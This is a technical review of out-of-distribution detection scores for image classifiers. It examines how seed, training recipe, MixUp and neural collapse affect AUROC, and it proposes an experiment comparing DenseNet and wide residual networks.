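| Score | SVHN, mean | SVHN, standard deviation | SVHN, range | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
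| MSP | 85.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 85.9 | 1.3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 87.7 | 1.3 |
| Energy | 84.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 87.8 | 1.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 63.9 | 21.5 |
| KNN | 76.8 | 14.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 24.1 |

KNN was the best of seven scores on house numbers with one seed and the worst with another. AUROC can't exceed 100%, so a range of 50 points means at least one network did no better than chance. However, the range makes the typical variation look larger than it was. If nine runs were identical and a tenth was 50 points lower, the standard deviation would be 15, almost exactly the published value, so a single failed run could account for most of the spread.

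The logit scores were far steadier. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, energy came first, the maximum logit second and MSP third in all ten runs. A 2-point lead for energy over MSP can therefore be reliable across retraining runs on one image set, though MSP had the best average on house numbers.

The maximum logit varied by 19 points between the three versions of ResNet and by only 5 between seeds, so the version probably mattered, assuming seeds affect the other versions about as much. KNN varied by 5 points between versions, well within its variation between seeds.

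Szyc and colleagues also varied which 10,000 images they drew from each OOD collection, which moved AUROC by at most 1.5 points. The epoch at which they stopped training mattered more. Late in training, when accuracy had leveled off, AUROC stayed nearly level on CIFAR-100 images but kept rising and falling on house numbers, enough to change which score was best.

### MixUp and the energy score

The most extreme result for a logit score came from training with MixUp, which blends pairs of images. On a ResNet trained this way, AUROC on house numbers was 88.6% with MSP, 51.3% with the maximum logit and 29.1% with energy, so a house number had a higher energy score than a CIFAR-10 photograph in about 71% of pairs. With ordinary cropping and padding instead of MixUp, energy reached 93.5%.

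Wang and colleagues had found the same order in a ResNet-18 trained with Mixup, but with much smaller gaps. The energy score adds at most 2.30 to the maximum logit, and it adds the most for uncertain images, so it can reorder many pairs of familiar and OOD images only if their top logits are close.

Suppose a familiar image has a top logit of 3 and nine others of −0.33, while an OOD image has two logits of 2.9 and eight of −0.725. The mean logit is zero in both cases. MSP ranks the images correctly, with 76% for the familiar image and 45% for the OOD image. The maximum logit also ranks them correctly, but only by 3 to 2.9. The energy scores are 3.28 for the familiar image and 3.69 for the OOD image, so the OOD image ranks higher because it has two high logits instead of one.

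The 29.1% figure comes from one training run and one image set. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the same network had an AUROC of 70.7% with energy and 82.2% with MSP. Its accuracy was only 89.4%, compared with 94.0% when trained with cropping and padding. The order of the three scores is better supported than the size of the drop, because Wang and colleagues independently found the same order over five runs.

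### Does the number of features explain the instability?

Szyc and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups of scores to what each has to estimate. A classifier needs only the boundaries between classes, and retraining reproduces those well. KNN and the Mahalanobis score depend on an estimate of where the feature vectors of in-distribution images lie. The ResNet in their study had about 2,000 features and was trained on only 5,000 images per class, which is little data for describing a region with so many dimensions.

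Their results fit this explanation only in part. KNN searches all 50,000 training images regardless of class, so the number of images per class doesn't limit it, yet it varied most. Under this explanation, variation should also be similar whenever the number of features and images stays the same. But when Szyc and colleagues merged the CIFAR-10 training and test images and split them again ten times, KNN's range on house numbers was 11.7 points instead of 50, while energy's rose from 4.8 to 8.8. Accuracy in these runs was 94.4%, compared with 92.7% in the seed experiment, so some other part of the setup may have changed too.

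The contrast between the groups is also weaker outside the ResNet. On a MobileNet-v2 trained on CIFAR-100, with 500 images per class, the results on house numbers varied across ten seeds by 18 points for energy and 23 for KNN. They varied by only 10 for a cosine version of the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a feature vector with the density around its neighbors.

The order of the scores reversed on text. Szyc and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, eight times to sort news into three topics and used a fourth topic as the OOD set. Across the eight runs, AUROC varied by 36 points with MSP, 23 with energy, 15 with KNN and 8 with the Mahalanobis score.

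A large number of features may still make distance scores less stable on some networks. All these experiments support the weaker claim that networks with the same accuracy can respond very differently to OOD images. The training loss is low when a network labels familiar images correctly, and many sets of weights can achieve this equally well.

### What a single DenseNet can establish

If two architectures are each trained once and the AUROC of each varies between seeds with standard deviation s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 · s from chance alone. A gap must be about twice that size to stand out from chance. Given the spreads in the seed experiment, the minimum gap is 4 points of AUROC for energy on house numbers, 1.2 points for energy on CIFAR-100 and 42 points for KNN on house numbers.

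With the same training schedule, energy's AUROC on house numbers was 91.32% for the ResNet-18 and 86.63% for the WRN-28-10, a gap of 4.7 points. The gap just exceeds the first of these limits but is well below the 10.5-point spread that Choi and colleagues measured for energy on their WRN-40-2 networks.

In the 2018 results, ODIN's FPR95 differed by 16 points between DenseNet and WRN-28-10. If FPR95 had a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, the difference between two networks would have a standard deviation of 7 points from chance alone, and a gap of 16 would be unlikely to be chance. But Hsu and colleagues' three DenseNets had standard deviations of 16 to 18 points on shrunken images, although with a different choice of ε. With that much variation, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 24 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of 16.

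Two results suggest that luck doesn't explain the whole gap. The two networks scored nearly the same with MSP, although an unusually good or bad training run should affect both scores to some extent. Liang and colleagues also trained new networks on CIFAR-100 and found a gap of the same size and direction between the two architectures. But they kept each architecture's training schedule, so a difference in training recipe could still explain the gap.

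### Neural collapse

If networks of equal accuracy differ in how they treat OOD images, a measurement of the features themselves might predict which score suits which network. Much of the recent work on this uses neural collapse, a pattern that the last-layer features of classifiers approach late in training. It has four parts:

1. The feature vectors of each class gather around their class mean.
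2. The class means, measured from the mean of all images, have equal lengths and are spread out evenly.
3. The weight vector of each class points in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network's label is the class with the nearest mean.

If the means of K classes are evenly spread, the cosine between any two of them is −1/(K − 1). For ten classes that is −1/9, or an angle of 96.4 degrees. Pearce and colleagues credit much of MSP's success to weight vectors arranged in this way.

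The pattern matters because each score relies on a different part of it. When each class forms a tight cluster, even a small distance from the class mean suggests that an image is out of distribution. When the weights also line up with the means, the angle between a feature vector and the mean of the predicted class helps indicate both the label and how well the image fits it. Without tight clusters, the features of in-distribution images are so widely scattered that the same distance or angle is weaker evidence.

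Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested whether collapse is associated with how the scores rank. They trained VGG-13, a plain convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. Each training run used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, or TinyImageNet. They used three training losses on VGG-13 and five seeds per combination. They compared 22 scores, which did not include ODIN.

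They used the six OOD sets from the 2020 energy comparison and sorted them into near, mid and far by distance in the features of the image-text model CLIP. "Near" therefore means the closest of these six, not an image set like CIFAR-100. For each combination, they used a rank-based statistical test to find the group of scores that did not differ significantly from the best one.

Their main measure, AUGRC, accepts images one at a time from the highest score down. At each step it records the share of all images that are both accepted and failures, and then averages over the steps. In the OOD tests they removed misclassified familiar images, so every failure is an OOD image. If π is the share of OOD images, it follows that

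$$\text{AUGRC} = \pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2$$

For a fixed mix of images, AUGRC thus ranks scores exactly as AUROC does, with lower values better.

On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were the most consistent top performers on near images. On mid images, energy, CTM and fDBD performed best. CTM uses the angle to the typical features of the predicted class, and fDBD uses the distance to the decision boundaries. On far images, the best scores were CTM, fDBD and NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbors with the logits. MSP and other scores based on probabilities were best at detecting the network's own errors on familiar images.

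Different scores did best on the transformers. Scores that measure the error in reconstructing the feature vector from a few main directions led on mid images, while ViM and other scores based on the part of the vector outside those directions led on far images. The transformers were also much less collapsed. The mismatch between their weights and class means, which is zero for perfect agreement, averaged 0.85 to 1.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13. The transformers and VGG-13 differed in both pretraining and architecture, so either could explain these differences.

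### Predicting a good score from the features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarized each network by eight measurements of collapse and tested whether pairs of networks with similar measurements also ranked the scores similarly. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the training method, and between 0.32 and 0.59 after a correction for performance on familiar images. This is only an association, because the degree of collapse was not controlled during training. According to the same paper, earlier work that did control it found that more collapse improves OOD detection, which is closer to evidence of a cause.

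They also trained a predictor on the VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks it had not seen. For each ResNet-18, the predictor used the eight measurements to shortlist about 8 of the 22 scores on average. The regret of a shortlist is the AUGRC of its best member minus that of the best of all 22 scores. Compared with always using CTM, the best fixed choice, the shortlist lowered average regret by 55% on near images, 75% on mid images and 80% on far images.

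That comparison favors the shortlist, because it sets the best of eight scores, chosen with hindsight, against a single score. A random shortlist of the same size is a fairer opponent:

| OOD images | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The reduction relative to random shortlists is 36% on near and mid images and 65% on far ones, so the measurements help predict which scores will work. But among scores computed only from the logits or probabilities, a random shortlist did no worse than the predicted one. Measuring collapse therefore does not yet help to choose between MSP, the maximum logit and energy.

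The predictor has two more limits for someone with a DenseNet. It transferred between two convolutional networks, but on vision transformers and on 47 ImageNet models it did about as well as random shortlists. It also rescales each measurement using the average and spread within an architecture, so applying it to a DenseNet requires a collection of trained DenseNets.

Differences in collapse might help explain the 2018 results. Longer training and weight decay both affect how far a network collapses, and Liang and colleagues gave their DenseNet three times as many weight updates as their wide networks. If the DenseNet was more collapsed, its logits might have separated familiar from OOD images more cleanly. Liang and colleagues published the DenseNet's weights, so anyone could measure how far it collapsed.

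### One architecture, 56 ways to train it

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different augmentations, losses and schedules, and tested 21 detection scores on each. Their eight OOD sets ranged from new object classes to digits and artificial patterns.

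Averaged over all scores, AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level it declined slightly, with a correlation of −0.08. Most networks below that level had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which lowers accuracy. Those above it include networks trained with MixUp and with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues observed that strong regularization of this kind compresses the features and narrows the range of top logits, so that familiar and OOD images overlap more. The small amount that the energy score adds for uncertain images does the most harm under these conditions.

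The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between network and score accounted for 21%, more than the network or the score alone. Particular scores suit particular networks, so the average performance of each score and each network leaves much of the result unexplained. The interaction's share rose to 33% when the near-OOD sets, on which every score did poorly, were left out.

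SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied considerably. Like ReAct and ASH, it did best or nearly best on the standard network. Researchers mostly develop such methods on that network, so Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the methods have become tailored to it. They recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics for networks with unusual training, and name KNN as one of the steadier choices.

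This seems to contradict the seed experiment on CIFAR-10, where KNN was the least stable score of all, but the two tests measure different things. Krumpl and colleagues averaged over eight OOD sets and used one network per training recipe, while the 50-point range in the seed experiment is for one OOD set and may come from one bad run. A score that is consistent on ImageNet also may not be good on CIFAR-10. Gram, which compares the correlations between channels with those of familiar images, was among the most consistent scores on the ResNet-50s. It came last of 14 scores in the tests on pytorch-ood's wide network, with an AUROC of 69.4%, though the two implementations may differ.

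The difference in accuracy between DenseNet and wide networks is too small to explain much of the gap between them. Accuracy affects AUROC because misclassified familiar images are hard to tell from OOD ones. Averaged over the 56 ImageNet networks, MSP's AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified familiar images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. Overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. The DenseNet and WRN-28-10 of 2018 differed in test error by only 1.1 points, so if the 23-point difference on ImageNet applied to them, accuracy would change AUROC by only 0.25 points, in favor of the wide network.

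Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers of three architectures, some of them on labels that included crowd workers' mistakes. When 9% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 96.1% to 87.9%, and KNN's fell from 93.6% to 90.1%. Label quality can therefore change AUROC by more than most published differences between scores, even when the architecture, images and score stay the same.

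### Four candidate causes

A DenseNet and a wide residual network differ in how they connect layers, in the length of the feature vector and usually in training recipe. Any two networks also differ in random seed. Researchers have isolated the effects of only the training recipe and the seed.

Szyc and colleagues varied only the seed for one ResNet. Five runs by Choi and colleagues give a rough idea of the seed's effect on WRN-40-2, and three runs by Hsu and colleagues do the same for DenseNet. Apart from the seed, Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training recipe, but they used ResNet-50 and ImageNet. Szyc and colleagues did the same on CIFAR-10 in their augmentation tests, with one run per recipe. Neither group trained a DenseNet or a wide residual network.

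The experiments have not isolated the effect of the number of features from that of the rest of the network. Widening a residual network lengthens the feature vector but also adds parameters. WRN-28-10 has twice as many features as a network with a widening factor of 5 and about four times as many weights. The three versions of ResNet probably differed in number of features, depth and size.

The connection pattern is the least studied of the four. In every comparison above between a DenseNet and a residual network, the networks also differ in size, and in most they differ in training recipe. ODIN and energy help a lot on MobileNet-V2, so stacking isn't necessary for a large benefit, though it may still contribute.

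### An experiment that would separate them

A direct test would be to train DenseNet-BC and WRN-28-10 each with its own usual number of epochs, batch size and weight decay, and also with the other's. Using ten seeds for each of the four combinations would mean training 40 networks.

The experimenter would compute MSP, temperature alone, full ODIN and energy on every network, with one ε fixed in advance for ODIN. The images should include the old LSUN and iSUN sets, correctly resized ones and CIFAR-100, since ODIN's success depends so much on how the images are prepared. Subtracting MSP's result from each other score's result on the same network would remove some of the random variation between training runs. If the wide network also showed the large gain from temperature when trained with the DenseNet recipe, training would be the main cause. If the DenseNet gained more than the wide network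 under both recipes, the cause would be the architecture.

Ten seeds should be enough to detect an effect as large as the one from 2018. If FPR95 has a standard deviation of 8 points between seeds, the difference between two ten-seed averages has a standard error of 3.6 points. With the 17-point standard deviation seen in Hsu and colleagues' DenseNets, the standard error would be 7.6 points, and a true gap of 16 points would probably still show.

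Separating the effect of the connection pattern from that of network size would require a second stage. A residual network of depth 100 with a widening factor of 1 has 16 blocks of two convolutions in each group, matching the 16 pairs in each DenseNet block. It has about 1.5 million parameters, which is twice the DenseNet's 0.8 million rather than 45 times as many. Its feature vector has only 64 entries, but a 1×1 convolution before the final averaging could raise that to the DenseNet's 342. Any remaining difference would come mostly from whether the network stacks its layers' outputs or adds them. Varying only the number of outputs from the added convolution would show how much the number of features contributes.

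Much of the software for this experiment already exists. The pytorch-ood library has a script that runs 29 scores, including MSP, ODIN, energy and KNN, on the OpenOOD v1.5 image sets of Zhang and colleagues. The script loads a single pretrained wide residual network, which the experimenter would replace with the newly trained networks.
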